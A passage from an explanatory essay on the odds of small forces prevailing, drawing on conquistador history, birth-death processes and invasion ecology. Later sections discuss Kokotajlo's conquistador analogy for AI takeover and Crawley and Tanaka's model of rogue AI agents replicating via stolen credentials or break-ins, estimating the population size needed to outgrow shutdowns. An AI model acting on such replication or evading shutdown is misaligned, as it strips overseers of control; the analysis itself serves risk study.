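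- In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men. Hunger, disease, shipwreck and fighting left four survivors.
- In 1553, Mapuche warriors in Chile killed Pedro de Valdivia and his whole party of around 50. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and had learned how the Spaniards used horses.

Conquest by small forces looks easier than it was when people remember the expeditions that succeeded and forget those that failed. If twenty expeditions each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Readers who know only about the successful commander, perhaps from his own book, will overestimate the next expedition's odds.

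This kind of selection cannot make independent luck a plausible explanation for Cajamarca, because at odds of one in 10^1,500, even a billion attempts would make no difference. It can explain a success that depended on shared luck, such as arriving just after a civil war or finding a ruler who accepted the invitation, because many expeditions looked for circumstances like these and a few found them.

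### The conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even though it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the region at the outset and is divided within itself. Its examples include Hernán Cortés, who overthrew the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years after 1507. Kokotajlo thought the conquerors had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but not enormously so. He concluded that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favorable circumstances, is less implausible than people often think.

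His argument concerns relative quality and how much of the enemy's strength a clever attacker can keep out of the fight, and Cajamarca supports him on both. It doesn't rely on luck in individual fights.

One objection is that the forces were not really small. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés at the siege of Tenochtitlan, and ships kept bringing more Spaniards. Kokotajlo's defenders can answer that recruiting allies is one way a small force prevails. That seems right, but Cortés's 500 or so men then set a precedent for joining and helping to lead a much larger coalition whose members had their own reasons to fight, not for winning a war of attrition against an empire.

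Another objection is that disease helped the Spanish, and an AI system might have no equivalent. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in 1520, and an epidemic probably killed Atahualpa's father and so led to the civil war that weakened the Incas. Disease can't account for Afonso's conquests, however, because the ports he attacked had been exposed to Old World diseases for centuries. Many of those ports also had guns of their own.

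For anyone who wants to estimate a success rate, the most important objection is selection bias. Kokotajlo picked three successes, and even Afonso failed at Calicut in 1510 and at Aden in 1513. This barely weakens the claim that such conquests are possible, since a single clear case would be enough to show that. But the three cases can't be used to calculate a success rate. That would require a list of all the small expeditions that attempted such conquests, with their numbers and outcomes, and the ones that failed worst probably left the fewest records.

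## Adding reproduction: the chance that a small population dies out

Cortés's force grew while it fought, which Lanchester's equations don't allow for. Growth matters even more to a few insects on a new island or the first cases of a disease, because they last only if they multiply before bad luck removes them all.

The standard model of this race is the linear birth-death process, in which each unit's rates of addition (λ) and loss (μ) do not depend on how many other units there are. Ten units gain and lose units ten times as fast as one. *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* (Kendall, 1948) also lets the two rates change over time. In one of its examples, from the study of cosmic rays, the loss rate keeps rising while the addition rate stays constant. The average population then rises and falls along a bell curve, and extinction is certain.

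### The odds from the first event

Suppose the rates are constant and a population starts with one unit. Call its chance of eventually dying out d. The first event is a loss with probability μ/(λ + μ), and that ends the population. Otherwise it is an addition, which leaves two units. Each of them starts a line of its own, and because the lines are independent, both die out with probability d². This gives:

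d = μ/(λ + μ) + λ/(λ + μ) × d²

The equation has two solutions, d = 1 and d = μ/λ. The chance that the population has already died out starts at zero, rises with time and levels off at the smaller solution. That is μ/λ if λ is greater than μ, and 1 if it isn't. A population of n units dies out only if all n lines do, so:

chance of extinction = (μ/λ)ⁿ if λ > μ, and 1 otherwise

If λ is 1.2 times μ, a population that starts with one unit dies out 83 percent of the time. The risk falls to 16 percent with ten starting units and to less than 3 percent with twenty. Bringing it below 1 percent takes 26 starting units. It would take 95 if λ were 1.05 times μ, and seven if λ were twice μ.

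A population can die out even though its average size grows without limit. In lecture notes at the University of Helsinki, Geritz explains that this is not a contradiction, because the average can grow as long as some populations survive. When λ equals μ, the average stays constant because a few large surviving populations offset those that have died out. Every population eventually dies out in this case, but it can take a while. With both rates at one a month, ten units have a 55 percent chance of lasting a year.

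As with casualties under the linear law, each change in the population is independent and has the same odds. If additions are 1.2 times as likely as losses, 54.5 percent of changes are additions. A population of ten units dies out if losses ever exceed additions by ten. Unlike a force in combat, the population has no enemy to exhaust, so it succeeds by growing so large that it is very unlikely to die out. Biologists call this establishment.

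### When failures happen, and how survivors look

The chance that one unit's line has died out by time t is:

p(t) = μ(ρ − 1) / (λρ − μ), where ρ = e^((λ − μ)t)

Allen, in lecture notes from Texas Tech University, gets this by setting z to zero in the process's generating function, which encodes the probability of every population size. For n units, the chance is p(t)ⁿ. The table uses λ = 1.2 and μ = 1 a month, so a unit lasts a month on average.

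| Months | One unit: extinct | Ten units: extinct | One unit: average size, all lines | One unit: average size, surviving lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | <0.1% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 69% | 3% | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 78% | 8% | 3.3 | 15 |
| 12 | 82% | 14% | 11 | 61 |
| 24 | 83% | 16% | 122 | 724 |

Of the populations that start from a single unit and eventually die out, more than half do so in the first month. Populations that start with ten units take longer to die out, and only about half of their extinctions happen within six months. Introduced species show the same early losses. According to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, most introduced populations die out within a few generations, and the share that become established ranges from about 10 percent for invasive weeds to 30 percent in conservation and pest-control programmes.

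The expected growth rate is 22 percent a month, but the last column of the table makes it look higher. Surviving lines average 61 units after a year, which is equivalent to steady growth of 41 percent a month. Lines that had a lucky start are more likely to survive, so anyone who measures only survivors will overestimate the growth rate, much as people who remember only Pizarro overestimate the odds of a small expedition. The error is largest early on. Once a line has a few dozen units, its growth settles to the ordinary rate.

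Studying only the lines that die out leads to the opposite error. These lines behave exactly as if the two rates were swapped, with additions at 1 a month and losses at 1.2. Their units would seem too weak to multiply, even though they were no different from the units in lines that thrived.

Early luck also has a lasting effect on the population's size. A population that starts with ten units averages 110 after a year, with a standard deviation of about 110. Later growth multiplies any lead or shortfall that luck creates in the first few months, so the standard deviation stays at roughly 105 percent of the average however large the population becomes. Independent chance matters less in a battle when the forces are larger, but in a growing population its effect depends on the number at the start. With a thousand founders, the standard deviation would be about 10 percent of the average.

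### When a few units do most of the multiplying

In the birth-death process all units have the same rates, but some happen to last longer and so add more units before they disappear. In many real populations the rates also differ between units. Epidemiologists have studied this variation closely, because a few infected people often cause most of the new infections.

Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, used contact-tracing data from eight diseases to estimate how unevenly people transmit them. They described the unevenness with a number k, which is lower when fewer people do most of the transmitting. For SARS, the respiratory disease that broke out in 2002 and 2003, they put k at about 0.16. If R is the average number of new cases per case, the chance d that a single case's line dies out solves:

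d = [1 + R(1 − d)/k]^(−k)

The birth-death process is the special case k = 1 with R = λ/μ, and the equation then gives μ/λ again. The table shows the effect of changing k while R stays at 1.2.

| Unevenness | Units that add nobody | One unit dies out | Ten units die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large k (equal expected numbers) | 30% | 69% | 2% |
| k = 1 (birth-death process) | 45% | 83% | 16% |
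| k = 0.1 | 77% | 97% | 72% |

With k = 0.1, more than three quarters of the units add no new ones, and a population of ten will probably die out before it produces one of the rare units that add many. The average over all populations is the same in every row, so the few that survive must be larger. In the long run, a surviving line that started from one unit is about 31 times the overall average when k is 0.1, compared with six times when k is 1. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues likewise concluded that uneven transmission of a disease makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive.

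Values this low are common. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a review in which 21 of 26 studies of COVID-19 found significantly uneven transmission, with between 1 and 38 percent of people causing 80 percent of infections. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1, assuming that each case infected 2.5 others on average. With those figures, the chain of infections started by a single imported case would die out 86 percent of the time. If k were 1, it would die out only 40 percent of the time.

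That estimate of k came from comparing the sizes of outbreaks in different countries. If some countries contained the virus better than others, part of the variation was between countries rather than individuals. More founders can make up for variation between individuals. Even with k at 0.1, about twenty imported cases would bring the chance of extinction down to 5 percent. They would reduce it much less if the variation came from something that affects all twenty at once, such as how well a country contains the virus.

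### Events that remove everyone

The birth-death process removes units only one at a time. (An attacker who removes a fixed number of units a month, whatever the population's size, is a different case.) A flood, a hard frost or a single discovered hiding place can remove the whole population at once. Mathematicians call this killing, and *Extinction probability in a birth-death process with killing* derives bounds on the odds when the rate of such events may depend on the population's size. If they arrive at a constant rate c, the calculation is simple. The population has to avoid dying out one unit at a time and also has to avoid the event:

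chance of lasting until t = [1 − p(t)ⁿ] × e^(−ct)

With λ = 1.2 and μ = 1 a month, a population that starts with ten units has an 86 percent chance of surviving a year. If an event that removes every unit arrives at rate 0.1 a month, or once every ten months on average, that chance falls to 26 percent. The chance of surviving two years is 8 percent, and of surviving five years about 0.2 percent. With such events, the population is certain to die out eventually, however fast it grows.

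Starting with more units hardly helps. With a thousand units, ordinary bad luck is no longer a danger, but the chance of lasting a year is still only 30 percent, which is the chance that no event occurs in that time. Reducing the rate of these events to 0.01 a month would help far more, giving the original ten units a 76 percent chance.

Dispersal also helps if it prevents one event from reaching every unit. Suppose the ten units split into two groups of five, each group faces its own events at rate 0.1 a month, and new units stay with their group. The chance that at least one group lasts the year is 34 percent. With ten separate groups of one, it is 43 percent. Without such events, the split would make no difference, because the ten lines would be independent however they were grouped.

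Extinction can be certain even when no single event is sure to remove every unit. Suppose each event removes each unit with a 90 percent chance, and events again arrive at 0.1 a month. The average population still grows, from ten to about 37 in a year. But long-run survival depends on the growth of the logarithm of population size, because growth and these losses both multiply the population. Ordinary growth adds 0.2 a month to the logarithm, and the events subtract an average of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. On average, the logarithm falls, so the population eventually dies out. The average population grows only because of a shrinking minority of populations that have so far had few events. If each event removed only half the units, the population could survive indefinitely.

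### Good sites and bad sites

Founders in the same place also share its climate, food and predators. Suppose λ/μ is 1.5 at half of all sites and 0.9 at the other half, and nobody knows which sites are which. Ten founders then have a 51 percent chance of dying out, because they almost always survive at the good sites and always die out eventually at the bad ones. Starting with twenty founders lowers the chance only to 50 percent. Putting the average ratio of 1.2 into the formula would give a chance of just 16 percent for ten founders.

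This is shared variation again, and it limits what numbers can achieve in the same way as uncertainty about relative quality does in a large battle. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, built it into the formula that ecologists use for introduced species. The basic version is:

chance of establishing = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here N is the number of founders and p is the chance that a single founder leaves a lasting line of descendants, which is 1 − μ/λ in the birth-death process. Duncan and colleagues let p vary from place to place, which makes large founding groups fail more often than the basic formula predicts. They argue that most real data sets should show this.

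### Counting founders

Species introductions test these odds much better than battles test Lanchester's, because people have released animals and plants thousands of times and often recorded how many. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies that reported 96 relationships between the number of founders (or a proxy for it) and whether the population became established. In every group of studies they examined, more founders meant a better chance of establishment on average. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was weaker for plants, perhaps because many plants can reproduce alone.

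In the eleven studies that were experiments with usable raw data, ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of success by about 11, with a plausible range from 7 to 18.5. The chance of success rose most between 10 and 100 founders. Populations usually failed near 10 and usually established near 100, though never with certainty. Cassey and colleagues conclude that keeping a species out requires limiting releases to single figures, and that even this doesn't remove the risk.

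The basic formula also predicts that more founders improve the chance of success, but with a steeper rise than in the meta-analysis. Under the formula, ten times as many founders always multiply the odds by more than ten, and by far more once success is likely. If ten founders have a 20 percent chance, the formula gives a hundred founders 89 percent, while the meta-analysis's multiplier of 11 gives them about 74 percent. The comparison is rough because the meta-analysis fitted one multiplier to the whole range, but one would expect a shallower curve if founders share some of their risks.

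Historical records of bird introductions show a much weaker effect of founder numbers. Moulton and Cropper argued in 2019 that these records showed no effect at all, but Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same 832 introductions in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* and found a clear one. Moulton and Cropper had run one of their tests only on releases of two to ten birds, too narrow a range to reveal much, and had miscalculated the uncertainty in the other. In the smallest size class, 64 of 227 introductions succeeded, or 28 percent. The correct uncertainty range is 23 to 34 percent, but the original chart showed it extending from below zero to almost 100 percent.

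Moulton and Cropper also objected that success could explain the high totals, since people may have sent more birds to places where the first ones were doing well. Blackburn and colleagues reply that founder numbers also predict success among birds released all at once, and that experiments, which can't have this problem, show the effect too. Together, these two findings seem to establish that the effect exists.

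In the raw bird data, having ten times as many founders multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.4. Allowing for the type of bird and the location raises that figure to 2.6, partly because people released game birds in large numbers and game birds tend to fail. Even 2.6 is far below 11. Blackburn and colleagues attribute many of the failures to unsuitable places, where even a large group could not have survived.

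### Psyllids on a 135-kilometre line

In a controlled field experiment, Memmott, Craze and colleagues (2005) released chosen numbers of psyllids, small sap-sucking insects meant to control a weed, at 55 points along a 135-kilometre line in New Zealand. Duncan and colleagues published the five-year outcome of each release in *Appendix 1 Data and R code to produce Figure 2*. The last column of the table gives the number of successes that the basic formula predicts with its best-fitting value of p, about 3.7 percent per insect.

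| Planned number | Average actually released | Releases | Established | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 10 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 10 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 25.7 | 10 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 90 | 79.2 | 10 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 270 | 205.2 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The formula gets the general shape right with a single number, but the smallest groups did better than it predicts and the groups of about 80 did worse. One of the planned pairs turned out to be a single insect, presumably a fertilised female, and it founded a lasting population.

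Ten releases of each size are too few to be sure, and luck could explain the gap at any one size. But together the gaps follow the pattern expected if sites varied in quality, so that a few insects were enough at some points on the line and eighty were too few at others. If the insects needed company, the pattern would be reversed, with the smallest groups doing worse than predicted. Williams (2021) found signs of such a need in releases of a leaf beetle, so the psyllid result may not hold for other insects.

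### Two dung beetles

Australian scientists introduced dung beetles between 1969 and 1984 to clear cattle dung from pastures. Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, compared two of the species and found that the number of founders affected establishment much more for one than for the other.

Of 293 introductions of the beetle *Onthophagus gazella*, 223 succeeded. The groups released ranged from 53 beetles to 7,380, but their size explained almost none of the variation in outcome. Success depended on climate. All 37 introductions failed where the temperature in the wettest quarter of the year averaged below 15 °C, and all 172 succeeded where it averaged above 25 °C. At the cold sites the birth rate λ was presumably below the death rate μ, in which case a population eventually dies out however many founders it has.

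For *Onitis alexis*, 46 of 98 introductions succeeded, and larger groups did better. The basic formula fitted about as well as the version with varying sites. The average p was only 0.0019, so a group needed roughly 365 beetles for an even chance of success. Even here, the formula poorly predicted which introductions would succeed, though it can give a reasonable success rate for groups of a given size.

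The environment was also important in a laboratory experiment on fruit flies, where temperature mattered more than either the number of founders or the number of introductions (*Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment*).

### When there is little room to grow

Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, tested a different assumption, that a population can keep growing. They started 842 populations of flour beetles in small boxes, with twenty founders each and food poor enough to limit expected growth to about 20 percent a generation. Some populations got all twenty at once, and others got them in two, four or five batches, one per generation.

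About a fifth of the populations that got all their founders at once had died out by the seventh generation. A version of the birth-death formula with separate generations predicts that less than 1 percent would. Only females lay eggs, so it is fairer to count about ten lines instead of twenty, but that raises the prediction only to about 9 percent.

Crowding probably explains much of the rest. The adults eat eggs, and they eat more of them when the box is crowded. The surviving populations that had received several batches averaged fewer than 50 beetles. In the linear process, a population that survives its first generations soon becomes too large to die out by chance. These populations never became that large, and extinctions accumulated steadily through the experiment instead of coming mostly at the start. A population that is limited to a small size eventually dies out, even if λ exceeds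 μ when it is uncrowded.

Koontz and colleagues also varied the food at random in half of the boxes, so that expected growth ranged from a 12 percent loss to a 33 percent gain per generation. This had no detectable effect on survival by the end of the experiment. Each bad spell was mild and lasted only one generation, so good and bad spells could cancel out, which cannot happen when the climate is permanently unsuitable.

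By the seventh generation, 98 percent of the populations that had received five batches of four founders were alive, compared with about 80 percent of those that had received all twenty at once. In the linear process, timing would not affect eventual survival, because twenty founders start twenty independent lines whenever they arrive. In the boxes, 104 of the 602 populations that received more than one batch died out and were restarted by a later batch at least once. But the last batch also had less time to die out. When Koontz and colleagues instead compared populations three generations after their final batch, the difference between one batch and five was no longer statistically significant.

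## Combining growth with attack: when a small population must pass a critical size

In the birth-death process, each unit's risk of loss does not depend on the size of the population. This fits disease or old age, but not a team of hunters who can deal with only a limited number of targets a month. Against such a team, each unit is safer in a larger population, and a population that starts too small will probably die out even if its units multiply quickly.

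Lanchester's laws already cover both kinds of loss. Suppose H hunters attack a population of n units. If they fire into an area, as under the linear law, each unit's risk is the same at every population size, and the chance of extinction is the usual (μ/λ)ⁿ. Extra hunters raise μ but do not create a critical size. If the hunters instead target units one at a time, as under the square law, each hunter removes units at rate b regardless of how many remain, so the total loss rate is c = bH.

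### Hunters with a fixed capacity

The population adds units at rate λn and loses them at rate c. The two rates are equal when n is:

x = c/λ

The critical size is the population at which growth equals losses to attack. If ten hunters each remove one unit a month and each unit adds one a month, the critical size is ten. If chance played no part, five units would last about three weeks and nine about ten weeks, while eleven would grow to 30 in three months and more than 400 in six.

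To bring chance back in, let s(n) be the probability that a population of n units never dies out. Bansaye and Méléard (2015), in *Some stochastic models for structured populations*, derive a recurrence for any birth-death process by considering the first event, much as Brown did for battles. With additions at λn and losses at c, it becomes:

s(n + 1) − s(n) = (x/n) · [s(n) − s(n − 1)]

The first unit raises the chance of survival from zero to s(1). The second raises it by x times as much, the third by x²/2 times as much, and the next by x³/6 times. All these steps must add up to 1, because a large enough population is practically certain to survive. The sum 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … equals eˣ, so s(1) is e⁻ˣ. The steps are then exactly the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean x, the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events. The chance of survival is therefore:

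s(n) = P(Poisson(x) ≤ n − 1)

When the critical size is 10, a population that starts with 5 units survives 3 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for 10 units and 92 percent for 15. A population that starts with a single unit survives about once in 22,000 tries.

Luck matters less when the critical size is larger. With a critical size of 100, a population of 80 survives about 2 percent of the time and one of 120 about 97 percent. A population of 50 survives only about once in a hundred million tries, although it is at half the critical size, like the population of five in the smaller example. The outcome is in real doubt only when the population is within about 2√x of the critical size x, which is about six units when x is 10 and 200 when x is 10,000.

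When a population faces both hunters and ordinary losses, as many do, its critical size is c/(λ − μ). If c = kμ for a whole number k, the chance of survival equals the chance of getting at least k + 1 heads in n + k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − μ/λ. The table compares three populations. The first faces only hunters, with x = 10. Each month, the second adds 1.2 units per existing unit, loses one per unit to ordinary causes and loses two in total to hunters, so its critical size is also 10. The third has the same ordinary losses but no hunters.

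| Starting units | Hunters only | Hunters and ordinary losses | Ordinary losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 60% |
| 10 | 46% | 32% | 84% |
| 15 | 92% | 56% | 94% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 73% | 97% |
| 30 | >99.9% | 92% | 99.6% |

The first two populations have the same critical size but quite different chances of survival. The second gains and loses units much faster relative to its net growth, so random fluctuations are more likely to push it across the critical size in either direction. The chance of survival therefore can't be estimated from the critical size alone.

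An error in c affects every unit, so it is another form of shared variation. Suppose an analyst believes that the critical size is 100 but allows a 5 percent chance that the hunters are less capable and the critical size is 40. Fifty units then have a nearly 5 percent chance of surviving. Almost all of that chance comes from uncertainty about the hunters, because the chance of surviving if the critical size is 100 is only one in a hundred million.

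### Hunters who search, tire, grow or take losses

The Poisson formula assumes that hunters remove the last unit as quickly as the hundredth, but the last few are usually harder to find. A common correction multiplies c by n/(n + h), where h is the population size at which the hunters remove units at half their maximum rate. This lowers the critical size from x to x − h, and if h is larger than x, there is no critical size.

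The correction makes the most difference to the smallest populations. If x is 10 and h is 5, it raises the survival chance of five units from 3 percent to 44 percent, and that of a lone unit from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 26. Lanchester's exception for hidden forces applies here too.

The formula also assumes that the hunters take no losses, gain no recruits and never tire. Suppose instead that each unit of the population removes hunters at rate a, and that the number of hunters grows at rate g, which is negative if they tire or lose their funding. Leaving chance out:

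dn/dt = λn − bH

dH/dt = gH − an

The population wins if it starts with more than this many units:

critical size = 2bH / [(λ − g) + √((λ − g)² + 4ab)]

If neither side grows, this reduces to Lanchester's square law. If the hunters neither grow nor take losses, it reduces to c/λ. The table applies it to ten hunters who each remove one unit a month from a population in which each unit adds one a month.

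| Hunters | Critical size |
|---|---|
| Fixed number, no losses | 10 |
| Grow at half the population's rate, no losses | 20 |
| Grow at the population's rate, no losses | None: the hunters always win |
| Shrink at half the population's growth rate, no losses | 6.7 |
| Fixed number, each unit removes one hunter a month | 6.2 |
| Grow at the population's rate, each unit removes one hunter a month | 10 |

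A team of hunters that is too small at first can still win if it takes no losses and grows at least as fast as its target for long enough. A target population that can fight back needs fewer units at the start, but the critical size falls only from 10 to about 6, even when each unit fights as well as a hunter.

### What mathematicians have proved when both sides grow

Popov, Shcherbakov and Volkov (2020), in *Linear competition processes and generalized Pólya urns with removals*, studied the random version of this contest, the stochastic square law with births added at the same rate on both sides. They proved that one side is certain to die out, that either side can be the survivor, and that the survivor then grows without interference. This holds even if both sides multiply much faster than they kill, when one might expect both to survive.

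Their theorem doesn't give the odds, but for large forces of equal quality the bell curve does. Without chance, equal growth makes no difference to who wins, because it multiplies both sides by the same factor. With chance, it helps the smaller side. If each unit adds units at rate λ and kills at rate b, the earlier formula for θ becomes:

θ ≈ −√((λ + 3b)/(λ + b)) · (N − M)/√(N + M)

A force of 100 beats a force of 120 about 1 percent of the time without growth, and about 3 percent of the time if units multiply as fast as they kill. With faster growth, the chance approaches 9 percent, the same as for duels. Births are also random, so the smaller force can make up its deficit with a lucky run of early births before the battle is decided.

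Reinforcement from outside, by contrast, keeps a beaten side in existence without letting it recover, because the enemy destroys new units almost as soon as they arrive. In *Boundary effect in competition processes* (2018), Shcherbakov and Volkov gave each side a steady trickle of new units, whatever its present size, and allowed the two growth rates to differ. One side still falls to zero at some point. New arrivals keep reviving it, but from some time on it never has more than one unit at once, while the other side grows without limit. If neither side can multiply and both rely on arrivals alone, a case they call the OK Corral with "resurrection", the limit for the losing side is two units.

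Real armies can't grow without limit. The lecture notes *War Duration* describe Bellany's 1999 model, in which each side has a maximum size and replaces a fixed share of its shortfall per unit of time. Heavier losses therefore bring faster resupply, and the two sides can settle into a stalemate. Suppose each side can field 1,000 soldiers and replaces 10 percent of its shortfall a day, and each soldier removes 0.05 enemy soldiers a day. Both forces settle at about 667 soldiers. If one side's replacement rate falls to 4 percent, it can't replace its losses fast enough and is defeated. Bellany concluded that modern wars are often won by attacking the enemy's supplies rather than its troops. The equations allow a side to win this way, but they leave out chance and can't show that wars are usually won like this.

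In *Majority consensus thresholds in competitive Lotka–Volterra populations*, Függer, Nowak and Rybicki (2024) studied two species of bacteria that reproduce, die and kill each other when they meet. Biologists who build circuits out of bacteria want the species that starts in the majority to win reliably. Függer and colleagues asked how large a lead that species needs for its chance of losing to be at most 1/n, where n is the total starting population.

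If each clash kills one of the two bacteria at random, the larger species needs a lead of at least the order of √n to win reliably, as in Lanchester battles. When n is large, a far smaller lead, of the order of (log n)², is enough if each clash kills both. This is because a clash that kills one bacterium changes the gap between the species at random, while a clash that kills both leaves the gap unchanged. Only ordinary births and deaths can then reverse a lead, and the minority has little time for that to happen. A smaller force therefore has a much better chance when each clash kills one unit at random than when it kills one on each side.

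Infighting helps the minority even more, because the majority loses more of its members to it. Függer and colleagues show that when bacteria kill their own kind as readily as the other species, and both bacteria die in each clash, a species' chance of winning equals its share of the starting population. Ten bacteria facing ninety would win 10 percent of the time, whereas in an open fight under the square law they would have practically no chance.

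### Safety in numbers: the Allee effect

A critical size can also exist without an attacker, if units do better in groups. Biologists call this the Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 he and Bowen found that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) lists other reasons why small populations do badly, including difficulty finding mates, inbreeding and greater vulnerability to predators.

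*Demographic stochasticity and extinction in populations with Allee effect* (2018) distinguishes between weak and strong Allee effects. A small population still grows under a weak Allee effect, though slowly, while under a strong one it shrinks on average when it is below a threshold. Fixed-capacity hunting is a strong Allee effect because each unit's share of the losses is c/n, which exceeds λ whenever n is below x.

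*Allee effects in stochastic populations* (2002), by the statistician Brian Dennis, shows that when growth is random, a population's chance of reaching a given large size before falling to a given small one rises with its starting size. The chance rises most steeply at the critical size of the deterministic model, whatever kind of randomness is added.

In a birth-death process, each extra starting unit raises the chance of survival, and the ratio of each increase to the one before it is the loss rate divided by the addition rate. Below the critical size this ratio is above 1, so each extra unit helps more than the last, while above the critical size each helps less. In the ordinary birth-death process with λ above μ, the ratio is below 1 at every size, so the first unit always helps most and random losses alone don't create a threshold.

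In *What Minimal Numbers Are Necessary for a Species to Maintain Itself*, Dennis suggested testing for an Allee effect by looking for this shape in records of released animals. The test would need many releases above and below the suspected threshold. The psyllid data show no sign of such a threshold.

A population that has passed the threshold can still die out if food or space limits its size. It fluctuates around a stable level until a long enough run of bad luck carries it back below the threshold. According to *Stochastic models of population extinction*, the average time to extinction depends mainly on how long chance takes to push the population from its stable level down to the critical size, since the rest of the decline is likely to follow. *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes* (2026) derives precise estimates of that time for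 a model with both a critical size and a stable level, and shows that before extinction the population's size roughly follows a bell curve around the stable level.

### Crawley and Tanaka's model of AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the Allee effect to a rogue AI population, meaning AI agents that run without human permission and can add further agents. They might do this by stealing credentials that give access to a model, breaking into computers and installing one, or recruiting agents that are already running. An agent counts toward the population only if it is active and can help add others.

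If agents work alone, each makes its own attempt to add units and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ units on average, and the population loses a share μ of its units during the time one attempt takes. Counting time in attempts:

dn/dt = n · (κq − μ)

This is the average behaviour of an ordinary birth-death process, with κq in place of λ. The population grows if each agent is capable enough, whatever the population's size.

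If the agents cooperate, they make one joint attempt at a time, which succeeds with probability p(n). A success adds κ units for every existing unit:

dn/dt = n · [κ · p(n) − μ]

The population now grows only if p(n), the probability that a group of size n succeeds, is above μ/κ. If larger groups succeed more often, there may be a critical size that the population must pass before it can grow.

To find p(n), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the number of paths, and so the work, by a fixed factor. They assume that each extra level also solves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise fail, and that useful work is proportional to the number of agents. If a reference group of n₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, then:

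p(n) = 1 − (1 − p₀) · (n/n₀)^(−β)

The number β, which they call the collaboration gain, measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Setting p(n) equal to μ/κ gives:

critical size = n₀ · [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the population needs a success rate of 20 percent to maintain its size, and β is 0.035. A group of 16 therefore shrinks, but a group larger than about 463 grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable. They conclude that tests on small groups can't establish that large groups are safe. They want developers to test gradually larger groups in controlled conditions and re-estimate the critical size for each new generation of models.

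### How firm is the figure of 463?

Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a framework for discussion and don't claim that its predictions are accurate. The figure of 463 is very sensitive to its inputs. With β at 0.035, doubling the number of agents lowers the chance of failure by only 2.4 percent of its value, so reducing that chance from 90 to 80 percent takes a group 29 times as large. A small change in β or in the target greatly changes that multiple. The table changes one thing at a time. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the first row and the last three, and the others follow from their formula.

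| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain doubled to 0.07 | 86 |
| Collaboration gain halved to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| Losses a quarter higher | 2,900 |
| Losses a quarter lower | 82 |
| Useful work grows as n^0.72 | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off in large groups | 550 |
| Useful work falls in very large groups | Grows only between 761 and 2,610 |

Doubling the collaboration gain replaces the factor of 29 with its square root, so the critical size drops from 463 to 86. The evidence is too limited to determine which gain is right. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting software flaws and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, each from three data points. With the other inputs unchanged, these values give critical sizes from about 1,800 down to 88. This range is only illustrative, because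 the test didn't involve adding agents to a population.

The loss rate can change the critical size as much as the agents' abilities can. In this example, a defender who shuts agents down 25 percent faster raises the critical size about sixfold. Crawley and Tanaka assume that populations of every size lose the same share of agents, but they note that larger populations might be easier to detect. If so, the critical size would be higher, or no size might be enough. If defenders had a fixed capacity, the critical size would be lower, because each agent in a large population would be less likely to be shut down.

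I would first question the assumption that a joint success adds κ units per existing agent, so that a group of 1,600 gains a hundred times as much as a group of 16. This is reasonable if the agents find a way in that each of them can then use, but not if they capture one set of computers that can run a fixed number of agents. The chance of success rises much more slowly than the size of the group, so with a fixed reward, each agent's share of the expected gain falls as the group grows. Larger groups would then have worse prospects for growth than smaller ones, and the takeoff threshold would disappear.

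### Putting chance into the model

Crawley and Tanaka's equations follow only the expected number of agents, so a group just above 463 always grows and one just below it always shrinks. With chance included, a group's probability of growing would rise gradually with its starting size, as in Dennis's result. How gradually it rises depends on which events are random.

Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, which gives a break-even success rate of 20 percent. A successful attempt then multiplies the population by 1.8, and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. If agents are lost independently, chance differences in losses typically shift a population of 463 by about 2 percent per attempt. The outcome of the joint attempt shifts it by about 40 percent, because the variation is shared: all the agents succeed or fail together.

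A group of 1,000 is more than twice the critical size of 463, but has about a 39 percent chance of failing its first four attempts, which would leave it with about 410 agents. A group of 300 has about a 4 percent chance of succeeding twice in a row and reaching about 970. Even a group of 16 has roughly a one in 125,000 chance of succeeding six times in a row, which would take it past 463.

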